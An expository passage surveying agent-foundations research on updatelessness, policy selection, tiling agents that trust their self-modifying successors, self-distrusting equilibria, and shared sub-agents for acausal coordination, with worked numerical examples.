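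The method also works in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor is slower than the agent, so the agent can work out the prediction, and therefore what is in the closed box, before it chooses. If it reasons from that knowledge, it takes both boxes whatever the closed one contains. The predictor can learn to expect this despite being slower, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent instead selects its policy at an early enough step, it does not yet know the prediction, and the predictor has time to work out which policy it will select. The agent therefore selects the policy of taking only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

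Demski thinks policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent occasionally tries actions it doesn't favour to learn what they lead to. It wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of these experiments. Crossing for any other reason is safe.

If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would then explode. So if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove that crossing is bad. The agent therefore avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. Selecting the policy earlier only delays when the agent finds the proof. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano, who had contributed to the 2013 workshop's solution, doubted it.

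### How early the early stage should be

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick", partly because it depends on choosing f carefully and gives no guidance on how to do so. The early stage, like any other ancestor, can know too little or too much.

Many mathematical questions have no clear point at which ignorance ends. In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if a certain 100-digit number is composite. If it is prime, Omega gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid had it been composite. The paying policy is worth 110p − 10 dollars, where p is the probability that the number is prime, so paying is better only if p is above 1/11. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime, but the probability rises as the agent rules out small factors:

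| What the early stage has found | Probability of prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4% | −$9.50 |
| Not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 1.9% | −$7.90 |
| No prime factor below one million | 10.7% | +$1.80 |
| Composite, by a conclusive test | 0% | −$10.00 |

An agent will pay if it chooses its policy after ruling out all prime factors below one million, but it will refuse if it chooses after only the first few divisions or after the conclusive test. Nothing about the game itself shows at which stage the agent should choose.

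Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could choose how to use the stage that selects the policy. Soto replied that extra layers protect better against knowing too much but also give more influence to a very ignorant stage, so the agent still has to decide how early to begin. Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding immediately what to do about them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise a mugging or respond sensibly.

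An agent may not know how hard a question is. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* considered an agent that relies on short proofs. If it can't prove what a digit is, it can't prove that the digit is hard to find either, because a slightly longer proof might find it. A reply suggested that a logical inductor could avoid this problem by guessing from experience that a digit is hard to calculate.

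### Two types of updatelessness

Agents do well in both counterfactual mugging and Agent Simulates Predictor by choosing from an earlier standpoint, but Demski distinguishes the two problems by who gains. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the instance that takes only the closed box gets the million itself, which Demski calls *all-upside* updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to a possible self that the paying instance no longer believes in. Demski calls this *mixed-upside* updatelessness, and whether it is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior.

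A commenter thought that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. An agent that sees an empty box and leaves the $1,000 behind makes its own situation impossible, because the predictor would have filled the box. But an agent asked to pay Omega exists whether or not it pays. Someone agreed in a reply and described the difference in terms of commitments. Committing to take one box replaces some possible worlds with definitely better ones, whereas committing to pay Omega is a gamble.

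The distinction matters more when the uncertainty is logical. An agent's early stages can have quite different beliefs and still all see that taking one box is better, as long as they understand the predictor, but in the primality game a little more thinking can reverse the answer. Demski therefore suggested that an agent might need one mechanism with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and a rougher compromise for mixed-upside ones.

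Another commenter objected that this was a waste of time, because an agent that expects a mugging tomorrow would turn itself into one that pays, so no agent would remain updateless only in all-upside cases. Demski replied that full updatelessness might be incompatible with logical uncertainty. An agent might then have to find another way to avoid wanting to change itself, or accept wanting to.

### Whether impossible worlds should count

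*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) questions whether Omega can run this kind of mugging cleanly. Omega has to work out what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. But the traders in an inductor's market calculate pi in many ways, including through encrypted programs and programs that check their own work. To deceive all of them, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

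If Omega alters only the obvious calculations, its prediction depends on how the agent happens to calculate pi. Suppose the digit is odd, so Omega has to predict what the agent would do if the digit were even. One inductor relies on disguised calculations that Omega misses, so in Omega's simulation it still finds that the digit is odd, realises the request for money can't be real, and agrees to pay. Another inductor relies on calculations that Omega alters, so it believes the digit is even and refuses. Omega rewards only the first, although both follow the same strategy. This makes the problem unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

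The post also argues that an agent should learn everything that the predictor's imagined alternative leaves unchanged. Suppose Omega will pay $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 had it been 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the first bit 75% of the time. If it pays without looking, its policy is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. If it looks, it should pay only when the second bit is 1, which is worth

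0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625.

This works only if Omega keeps the second bit fixed when it imagines a different result for the first. If Omega would change both, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

The argument gives some guidance on how early the agent should select its policy. In the primality game, it should first run every test whose result Omega would leave unchanged, and then select its policy. But it can only do this if it knows how Omega imagines a composite number being prime, and a different Omega might imagine this differently. The post proves the result for ordinary probabilities, not for logical induction. It suggests that these problems are more about influencing the predictor's calculation than about caring about impossible worlds.

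A simpler response is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. A comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) recommends this because such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. The agent would pay Omega after a coin toss, but not after calculating a digit of pi unless it had already bound itself to pay. The commenter accepted this loss because such muggings are probably rare. However, the agent would apparently also do badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, where it would take both boxes because of something it learned by calculation.

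Soto doubted there is a sharp line between calculating and observing. For instance, an agent that reads a digit of pi off a calculator's display learns some mathematics by looking. He also thought similar situations could be common in bargaining, where other agents might gain by refusing to update on calculations. An agent that bound itself in advance against those agents would again be relying on a poor prior.

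### Ignorance in one part of an agent

Policy selection relies on finding a time at which the whole agent was ignorant. A forum comment argues that work on the problem goes wrong here, because a fact need only be unknown to some small part of the agent. One part could calculate the digit for ordinary bets, while another, which knows the rules of Omega's game but not the digit, decides whether to pay. This second part can learn the digit later if it needs it for some other purpose. It doesn't need to know everything the agent values either, since values are also a kind of knowledge.

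This would free the agent from selecting all its policies at the same stage of its thinking. The part that handles the primality game could know about small factors, while a part that handles some other game knew nothing about them. The agent would still need to decide what each part should know, and it would have to obey the small part's decision even after another part had shown that the number was composite. But the early self may be able to understand a part that stays small, and Garrabrant's argument depends on the early self being unable to understand its successor as a whole.

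## When a predecessor can trust its successors

Garrabrant's early self has to hand control to a successor it can't understand in detail, but it could still be content to leave the successor alone. In Demski and colleagues' definition, one instance *trusts* another if it doesn't want to modify the other when given the chance.

Trust in this sense is always relative to a set of possible modifications. For example, a manager may not want to change any single decision her deputy makes but still want to replace the deputy. A design *tiles* if its earlier instances trust its later ones, so that it repeats through time like a tile across a floor.

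Causal decision theory does not tile, because an agent that follows it would want to commit to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor made its prediction. A single good property seldom tiles by itself either. For example, an honest agent that cares mostly about winning arguments might remove its honesty. Demski and colleagues therefore study whole designs. They also apply the definition to separate agents, asking when people could trust an AI system and when an AI system would leave people free to change it.

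### Proving that a successor is safe

Early work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. To illustrate the difficulty, James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that answers two kinds of question. Someone may offer it chocolate, or show it another program's source code and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. Its designer wants it and every later successor to take the chocolate.

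Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when it can prove that the successor is good. Now suppose someone shows this program a copy of itself. The copy will accept whatever it can prove to be good, so before accepting the copy, the program has to prove this:

For every program Y, if there is a proof that Y is good, then Y is good.

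Löb's theorem implies that a system able to prove "if there is a proof of P, then P" can also prove P. The first program could then prove that Y, a program that refuses chocolate, is good. It can also prove that Y is not good, so its theory would be inconsistent. If its theory is consistent, the first program has to reject an exact copy of itself.

Payor's solution changes what the program has to prove by redefining "good". A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. When the program examines its copy, it needs to show only that there is such a proof for each successor the copy accepts. This is easy to show, because the copy doesn't accept a successor without one. The program therefore accepts its copy. It also accepts the original program and every successor that the original would have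 accepted.

The original program had to prove in advance that all later proofs would be correct, whereas the new one proves only that a proof will exist whenever a successor needs one. To conclude from this that every successor will take the chocolate, the program must also trust the theory used for the proofs, and it still can't justify that trust from within the theory.

The solution also fails for some successors that look just as safe. For example, a successor might accept others once it has proved that a proof of their goodness exists. The new program rejects this successor because the program can't infer that the proof of goodness exists. Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

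### Expected value instead of proof

An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect no gain from changing its successor; it doesn't have to prove that the successor is safe. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he didn't show that any probabilistic agent tiles. A probabilistic agent can believe that about 99% of the claims its successor rates at 99% are true, without having to accept any particular claim.

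Demski has since given up on the proof-based approach. In a reply under his project description *Seeking Collaborators*, he argues that probabilistic results can be strong enough and need less suspicious-looking tricks. He also thinks it is a mistake to demand a proof that every action is safe instead of trying to show that the system as a whole keeps its properties.

A probabilistic agent still needs some way to reason about itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found one in *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. But Demski points out that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed a stricter standard in 2013, the *Vingean principle*, under which a tiling result should allow for a predecessor that can't predict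 what its successor will do. For example, someone who writes a chess program stronger than herself may trust it to play well, but she can't predict its moves, since otherwise she could play as well as it does.

### UDT 1.1 gains nothing by rewriting itself

In Demski and colleagues' model, some actions rewrite entries in the agent's policy. Each of these actions has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside but rewrites nothing. For example, if the action is a robot changing its own circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so.

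Any policy that uses self-modification therefore has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Suppose a robot solders its own circuits at nine o'clock so that it will turn left at noon instead of right. Its effective policy is to pretend to solder at nine and turn left at noon.

Demski and colleagues assume *policy fairness*, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The theorem for UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, then takes three steps:

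1. Let π be any policy that uses self-modification, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
2. Since eff(π) uses no self-modification, it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy.
3. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers π.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if a bystander paid $100 to every robot whose circuits had really changed, soldering them would be better than pretending to have done so. The theorem also allows ties, so an agent might still rewrite itself when it has nothing to gain.

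Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single computation makes every choice. The robot at noon has nothing left to decide, so the robot at nine o'clock isn't trusting anyone. Even if the robot repeats the computation at noon, it does no significant reasoning about its other instances. Under UDT 1.0, by contrast, each instance chooses one action while unsure what the others will choose, so it has a reason to care whether they can trust one another.

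### UDT 1.0 and coordination traps

An agent running UDT 1.0 sometimes has a good reason to rewrite itself. In the red and green button problem, suppose the first instance thinks the second is only 20% likely to press green, but can rewire it:

| First instance's action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Press green | $2 |
| Press red | $4 |
| Press green and rewire the second instance to press green | $10 |

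It will rewire the second instance. To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume *policy coordination*, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each action in it, judged individually, must look at least as good as what the agent does. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single green press looks worse than a red one.

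Together with policy fairness, the assumption implies that the agent never strictly prefers to solder. Suppose it did at some observation. Its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy, so by policy coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation must look at least as good as soldering. But the effective policy contains no self-modification, so that action is an ordinary one, which contradicts the strict preference.

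Demski and colleagues again criticize their own theorem. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, not because the way it decides gives it grounds for trust. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

### Faith in joint argmax

In their last theorem, the predecessor's trust depends on what it knows about how its successor decides. The *max* of a quantity is its highest possible value, and the *argmax* is the option that gives that value. A predecessor can know that its successor will choose the argmax without knowing which option that is.

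The theorem covers only self-modifications that fix one action of one successor, and the action they fix can't itself be a self-modification. It also assumes a finer version of fairness, under which rewiring a successor to do x is worth the same as pretending to rewire it when it would do x anyway. Three more assumptions concern the predecessor's beliefs:

- *Knowledge of decision procedure*: it is certain that its successor will take the action with the highest expected utility, as UDT 1.0 calculates it.
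- *Action coordination*: it is certain that this action also belongs to the best pair, meaning the best combination of one action by the predecessor and one by the successor.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: it expects at least as much from "my successor will do its part of the best pair, whatever that is" as it expects from the best pair when it considers those two actions by name.

The proof compares rewiring the successor to do x with leaving it alone:

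1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire while the successor does x anyway.
2. This is one possible pair of actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the predecessor's best ordinary action, given that the successor does its part of the best pair, whatever that is.
4. By action coordination, the successor's part of the best pair is the action with the highest expected utility.
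5. The predecessor is already certain that its successor will take that action, so being "given" this adds nothing. What remains is the value of the predecessor's best ordinary action with the successor left alone.

Rewiring is therefore never strictly better. The argument never requires the predecessor to know what its successor will do, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally.

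Faith in joint argmax is a demanding condition, as a small example shows. Suppose a successor has three possible moves, worth 8, 6 and 5. The predecessor knows that its successor will calculate which move is best and make it. But the predecessor hasn't done the calculation itself, and thinks the successor is equally likely to choose the first move or the second. It therefore expects 7 from leaving the successor alone. If it also estimates that forcing the first move would be worth 8, it will want to force it. Faith in joint argmax rules out this doubt by requiring the predecessor to expect at least 8 from leaving the successor alone, so it can overestimate what its successor will achieve but not underestimate it.

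Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because a predecessor that can't foresee its successor's choice must still foresee how good that choice will be.

Action coordination is also a strong assumption, and the button example violates it. In the best pair of actions, the second instance presses green, but an instance that expects the other to press red will rate red higher. An earlier version of the proof, which is in the paper's appendix, used an even stronger assumption that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action is best at another. That excludes nearly every problem where instances need to coordinate their actions.

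Demski and colleagues think a later theorem could allow many more kinds of self-modification, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent that changes itself permanently never finishes seeing the consequences, so it can't learn whether such changes are good. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

### Successors that are still thinking

The proofs also assume that an agent can work out its own expectations, including its expectations about its expectations. Real agents have to learn these by thinking. Demski and colleagues hope for a tiling theorem for agents based on logical induction, but it is still a conjecture, and they describe two obstacles to proving it.

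One is that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are too poor for the agent to defer to them every time, so it needs a rule for when to use what it learns later. Demski and colleagues look for this rule in a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 11/12, and paying is worth

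100 × 1/12 − 10 × 11/12 = −$0.83.

As with the second bit in *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the agent should use this evidence only if Omega keeps it fixed when making its prediction. If Omega predicts what the agent would have done after seeing the same ten tosses, the agent should refuse to pay. If Omega averages the agent's behaviour over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay whatever tosses it saw. UDT 1.1 gives both answers without modification. It uses evidence unless the resulting action would affect how well things go in branches where the evidence was different, or how likely those branches are. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, because a bad prior would then do less damage.

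The other obstacle is deciding what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible set of beliefs. But in a logical inductor's market, a statement listing all of today's prices is far longer than any statement the market prices today.

In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat added rules for these very long statements. The rules let the agent treat each day's new prices as an observation. One rule requires today's price to equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. If a share costs 40 cents today and will cost either 70 or 20 cents tomorrow, the market must assign a 40% probability to the price of 70 cents. But the rules are incomplete, because a market can also satisfy them by assigning 100% probability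 to prices never changing.

*Seeking Collaborators* mentions that Eisenstat had also proved a limited tiling result for agents of this kind. According to a forum post that presents the proof, the agent eventually expects no gain from handing its next few choices to a quick, fixed procedure. The result only covers cases where the number of choices doesn't grow over time and the procedure doesn't depend on the agent's surroundings or beliefs. The agent also gets no evidence about what happens after rewrites it never tries.

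The post uses the example of a swimmer who wants to reach a distant island to explain why trust is harder to sustain over a long period. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, giving up on the way is worth −10, and staying ashore is worth 0. If the swimmer is 99% sure of completing each stage, she should attempt a crossing of up to 68 stages. With 69, her chance of completing them all drops just below a half, so she should stay ashore, even though she trusts herself almost completely at every stage.

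One commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* proposed requiring the chance of failure to shrink from one successor to the next. If the chance of failure were 1% for the first successor and halved with each one after that, the chances would add up to 2%, so the whole chain would succeed with a probability of at least 98%. Payor replied that someone would still need a reason to trust the probabilities.

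### Later attempts

After Demski gave a talk on these theorems, Garrabrant suggested improving them by letting UDT instances communicate. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) record that his first informal proof was wrong and that he restarted the formal version several times. Communication would clearly help with the buttons, where the message "I pressed green" would be enough.

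The resulting paper, *Communication & Trust*, also changed how the model treats self-modification. In the earlier paper, only special actions could alter the agent, and they always worked as intended. In the new one, the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its computation. For example, a robot climbing a ladder might fall and damage its processor without meaning to modify itself. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

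*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a draft with no named author, tries to replace the assumption of joint argmax with learning. Its simplest result is that if a predecessor undervalues its successor's choice by at most ε, then rewiring the successor can look at most ε better than leaving it alone, because no other step of the proof increases the error. In the example with the three moves, ε is 1.

The draft then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the payoffs. It argues that the agent's average error falls to zero, but this still allows occasional mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers rewiring, with an error of 1, only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By round 10,000, it has made this mistake 100 times, and its average error is 0.01 and still falling. That would be an excellent record for ordinary choices, but a permanent rewiring in a single bad round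 could destroy the design.

The average result also needs further conditions. In one version, the agent's action at one observation must carry no information about its action at another, and one of its actions must be best whatever its successor does. A weaker version requires only that the action the agent actually takes be best whatever its successor might do. The button example satisfies neither version, because green is better only if the other instance also presses green.

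According to the draft, neither condition is needed if the agent keeps trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. Such an agent would discover that pressing green twice pays $10. It could also learn what rewiring its successor is worth without doing it, by pretending to rewire it and then taking the action the rewiring would have forced. But this doesn't help an agent that faces its choice only once, as in Nesov's mugging.

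In the draft's learning model, the agent picks both actions from a single table of estimates. This is closer to the single computation of UDT 1.1 than to one instance trusting another. The longer proofs also deserve less confidence than the ε result until someone else checks them.

### Distrust that sustains itself

Most of these theorems exclude coordination traps by assumption. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* instead examines how an agent could remain in one forever. The following simple example works like the essay's. In an endless sequence, each instance chooses 0, 1 or 2 and adds that amount to a total they all want to maximise, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Each instance takes 1 if all earlier instances did, and 0 otherwise. They all correctly expect the others to follow this rule.

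| What the instances do | Total from the first step |
|---|---|
| All take 1 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| The first takes 2 and all others take 0 | 2 |
| All take 2 | 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 |

An instance that takes 2 gains 1 immediately and loses 9 afterwards, so no instance can do better by departing from the rule alone. The agent therefore collects 10 when it could have had 20. The more an instance cares about the future, the more reason it has to keep to the rule. If each step counts δ times as much as the one before, keeping to the rule is worth 1/(1 − δ), and taking 2 is better only if δ is below 1/2.

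These instances can even trust one another by Demski and colleagues' definition. If an instance takes 2 and rewires the next one to take 2 as well, the total is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, which is less than the routine's 10. To do better than the routine, it would have to rewire its next six successors together, for a total of about 10.4. An instance that can rewire only one successor therefore wouldn't rewire any of them, although it would change them all if it could. A tiling theorem that covers only one change at a time can't reveal this problem.

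The example also shows why successors might not want to carry out the punishment. If one instance takes 2 anyway, the rule requires the next instance to take 0. But the next instance can get 2 by breaking the rule and nothing by following it, even if it expects all its successors to take 0 whatever it does.

Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring *subgame perfection*: every instance must do what is best for it after any possible history, including histories that never happen. In this game, the requirement removes the trap. Let m be the lowest total that the instances would earn from any point onwards, after any history. An instance can always take 2, which gives it at least 2 + 0.9m. Since every instance does what is best for it, no total can be lower than this, so m is at least 2 + 0.9m and therefore at least 20, which the instances can earn only by taking 2 every time.

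According to the essay, subgame perfection may be the wrong standard. An agent that can fix its whole policy at the start can also commit to its threats. If it reconsiders whenever someone calls its bluff, it is unlike real people, who sometimes punish others even when it hurts them, out of vengefulness or through institutions such as prisons. The threat of endless punishment would be credible from an agent that distrusted its future selves enough to be willing to punish them.

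Deference can therefore keep a bad rule in place, because instances that defer to it would carry out the punishment even though doing so helps none of them. UDT 1.1 would never select this rule, because always taking 2 has a higher value ex ante. But an agent that picks up its rule from habit or from its predecessors, without comparing it with other rules, could defer to this one.

### Willpower and identity

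Dean, who stays up because he doesn't trust tomorrow's Dean to work, is in a similar trap. The essay traces this way of thinking about self-control to George Ainslie, who described willpower as a bargain between a person's present and future selves. The bargain holds without outside enforcement because people predict their own behaviour from what they have done before.

Suppose the person who takes 10 on Wednesday instead of waiting for 15 on Thursday faces the same choice every other day, eight times in all, and still gives a benefit d days away a weight of 1/(1 + d). Waiting today loses 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. But waiting all seven later times is worth about 2.67 more today than giving in every time. If the person expects today's choice to decide all the others, waiting is better. If they expect it to make only half that difference, waiting today adds just 1.33 in later benefits, which is less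 than the 2.5 lost, so they give in.

People's expectations about whether they will resist temptation tend to confirm themselves. Someone who has resisted before can expect to resist again, which makes it worth resisting today, while someone who has usually given in expects to keep doing so and sees little point in trying. Bénabou and Tirole (2004) modelled when people can learn to trust their own commitments. In their model, people are unsure how much willpower they have and judge it from their past behaviour, so a lapse gives them a reason to expect another.

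The essay also cites a 2025 model by de Font Reaulx, in which a person's "night" self keeps promises made by the "day" self to build a reputation for later rounds. The essay points out that this model treats the two selves as the same players in every round, although each round is supposed to be a different day.

These people all resist temptation because they expect to benefit later, not because they are deferring to a policy. They would have no reason to resist on the last occasion. Their reasoning would not give the instance that Omega asks for $10 a reason to pay, because Omega will never come back.

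The essay argues that people seldom reason about their future selves this explicitly. A recovering alcoholic usually refuses a drink because sobriety has become part of her identity, not because she has calculated how drinking would change her predictions about herself. The essay treats this identity as close to her model of herself. It acts as a *Schelling fence*, a boundary clear enough that all her instances can recognise and keep to it without conferring.

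The essay conjectures that something similar holds for some class of agents whose instances each act in the best way given their beliefs. The instances would share an identity that each respects and expects the others to respect. This would save a great deal of computation, because today's instance would otherwise have to consider what tomorrow's will believe about the next day's, and so on without end. The simplest such identity would be an intention to repeat a fixed cycle of actions, much as people organise their lives around routines.

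The conjecture has no proof yet. The essay says a proper treatment would need a fuller account of the instances' beliefs about each other's beliefs and a theory of which threats they would carry out. It also suggests that the preferences and design of a common ancestor could serve as the identity, which would make consulting an ancestor a special case.

Following an identity is not always deference. The alcoholic is deferring if she refuses a drink because she settled long ago that she doesn't drink, and would refuse even if drinking wouldn't cause her a painful crisis. If she stays sober only to avoid the crisis, she is responding to an incentive, like the person who sets three alarms.

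A shared identity can also keep a bad routine going. Charlie's guilt about going to bed comes from thinking of herself as hard-working. To escape the routine, she would have to compare it with other rules she could live by, and an identity is supposed to spare her that kind of calculation.

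## Small shared programs that several agents obey

The identity that keeps a recovering alcoholic sober is only a small part of her, but every instance of her has it and acts on it. Separate agents could coordinate through something equally small. A *shared sub-agent* is a small program that runs inside several agents, called its hosts. Each host gives the program some control over the host's actions. People who discuss the idea also call the program an adjudicator or a contract, and associate the idea with Vladimir Nesov, who introduced counterfactual mugging. The proposal exists mostly as short, rather abstract forum comments, so it helps to start with a game.

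### How the program coordinates its hosts

In Dai's game, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, win only if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Suppose that two strangers, P and Q, play instead. They run different code and may list the possible policies in different orders, so they can't rely on UDT 1.1's tie-break rule. They can still win in five steps:

1. P and Q find some *common knowledge*, meaning something that both know, that both know they both know, and so on. Here it is the rules of the game and the alphabet.
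2. Each packages this knowledge as the same small program, R.
3. Each gives R control over its choice between A and B, before seeing what R will choose.
4. R runs inside both agents. It doesn't yet know which of them is running it, so it chooses a policy for both. It lists the policies alphabetically as AA, AB, BA and BB, and takes the first that wins, which is A for player 1 and B for player 2.
5. Each host gives R its number and does what the policy assigns to that number.

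The order in which P and Q would have listed the policies no longer matters. According to a comment on *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, a post about voting and similar habits, R does the coordinating and P and Q merely follow it. To do this, R has to use functional decision theory, treating itself as an algorithm that runs in two places. If P and Q are branches of one agent, R can be their common ancestor.

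The third step makes this a case of deference, but P still needs a basis for choosing R over other programs. According to a comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an essay defending trade between agents that never interact, an agent should choose a contract by its own values rather than by the specific consequences of following it. Agents usually can't know those consequences until everyone has signed and the program has examined its situation. The program then pursues its own values, which may differ from those of every host. Its policy can also depend on who has signed, so an agent can influence the other hosts by signing.

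Like a common ancestor, R can contain too much or too little information, and the right amount depends on the agents it serves. If P included something Q didn't know, P and Q would end up with different programs. But if both know how much control each has given R, R can use that information. For example, a program that controls its hosts' spending but not their speech shouldn't choose a policy that requires them to make promises.

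Agents that can communicate can write their program down and agree on it. Laws, social norms and moral principles work somewhat like this, since each governs a narrow part of behaviour in the same way for many people. Without communication, agents have to arrive at the same program independently, which is much harder.

### Cooperation by similarity

Agents can also cooperate without building anything together if their whole decision procedures happen to be correlated, as with the psychological twins. According to *Acausal Trade*, a reference page on trade without communication or causal influence, this works only if each agent can predict the other. If one agent is too simple to predict its partner and defects, a smarter partner will foresee this and defect too.

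An example in *Canaletto's Shortform* lets us calculate how strong the correlation must be. You want good A, but you can make only half a unit of A or a whole unit of B. A distant agent wants B, but can make only half a unit of B or a whole unit of A. If each of you makes what the other wants, you both get 1 unit instead of 1/2. But if the other agent makes A for you and you make A for yourself, you get 1.5 units.

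Let q₁ be the probability that the other agent does its part if you do yours, and q₀ the probability that it does its part if you don't. Doing your part is worth q₁, and not doing it is worth 0.5 + q₀, so doing your part is better only if q₁ − q₀ is above 0.5. Canaletto thinks it would be very hard to establish that another agent's decision depends on yours, especially since each side can gain by appearing cooperative and then not cooperating.

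Honest agents can also get these probabilities wrong and never find out. In one forum post's example, Alice decides against a commitment because she expects Bob to respond badly, although he would have responded well. Since she never makes the commitment, she never sees evidence that she was wrong. She and Bob could become excellent at predicting what actually happens and still miss the same opportunity repeatedly.

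In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a commentary on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares argues that agents need to share only a decision algorithm to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and that this algorithm is "notably smaller than your entire mind". If he and Carlsmith played a stag hunt, both would recognise the game, do the same short calculation and hunt the stag. But if they each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they would probably fail, because a drawing depends on much more of each person. Soares concludes that the shared algorithm governs both players and that neither player controls the other. Carlsmith found this coherent but expected the discussion to turn into a debate about the best way to talk.

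In the stag hunt, both players already happened to have the same algorithm, whereas P and Q deliberately build R from what they know about each other. Building R is less demanding, because two agents can share some knowledge without either knowing the other's whole decision procedure. Suppose P and Q have a 99% chance of matching on any one detail, independently of the rest. A program that depends on ten details then has about a 90% chance of being the same in both. For a program that depends on 1,000 details, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

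The programs need not be identical either. P and Q may be too complicated to analyse each other, but each can build a program that is designed to work with the other's program and small enough for it to analyse. In Dai's game, P's program could contain the finished rule "A for 1, B for 2" while Q's program works the rule out. Some non-identical programs that read each other's code have also been proven to cooperate.

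One forum comment adds that a shared program could start small and become more capable than its hosts were when they built it, as long as its instances kept track of each other. The hosts would then have given control to something they no longer understand, which is Garrabrant's problem of robust delegation.

### Ten agents and a common project

Suppose ten agents who cannot communicate can each contribute to a common project. An agent that contributes loses 1, and every agent, including the contributor, gains 0.4. Contributing therefore leaves an agent 0.6 worse off if its choice doesn't affect what the others do. If all ten contribute, each gets 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3. If nobody contributes, they all get nothing.

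Now suppose that k of the agents host a program R, which controls whether they contribute, and that the others never contribute. If R prescribes contributing, each host gets 0.4k − 1 and each of the other agents gets 0.4k:

| Number of hosts | Each host gets | Each other agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | (none left) |

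If R aims to benefit its hosts and knows how many there are, it prescribes contributing when there are at least three.

R may have to estimate the number. Suppose each agent hosts R with probability s, independently of the others. A host can then expect 9s other hosts, so the policy of contributing is worth

0.4(1 + 9s) − 1 = 3.6s − 0.6

to each host, which is positive when s is above 1/6. At s = 0.2, the ten agents include only two hosts on average, but R should still prescribe contributing. An agent that hosts R can expect 1.8 others, which makes 2.8 including itself. The ex ante calculation agrees, since the hosts' expected total payoff is 36s² − 6s, which is also positive when s is above 1/6. R doesn't need to know which agents host it, only how common hosts are.

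What R prescribes also depends on whose benefits it counts. A version that counted the benefits to all ten agents would prescribe contributing even with a single host, because each contribution costs 1 and produces 4. A selfish agent would have reason to prefer the version that counts only the benefits to R's hosts. The agent could choose between the two versions by comparing their aims, without first finding out what either would prescribe today.

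An agent that hosts R can still gain by disobeying it. If all ten agents host R and one of them keeps its contribution, that agent gets 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 instead of 3. Keeping the contribution gains it 0.6 however many others contribute. *Acausal Trade* discusses a similar objection, that an agent could wait until its partner has committed itself and then cheat. The usual answer is that cheating would be strong evidence that the partner is cheating too. But this answer again relies on the agents being similar, and it doesn't cover a host that disobeys for a reason the other nine don't share.

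People may already coordinate in roughly this way. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* argues that some people vote or recycle because they expect others who reason like them to make the same choice. It suggests that almost nobody pays extra tax voluntarily because there is no comparable group of potential payers. In the ten-agent example, the tax case would correspond to s below 1/6.

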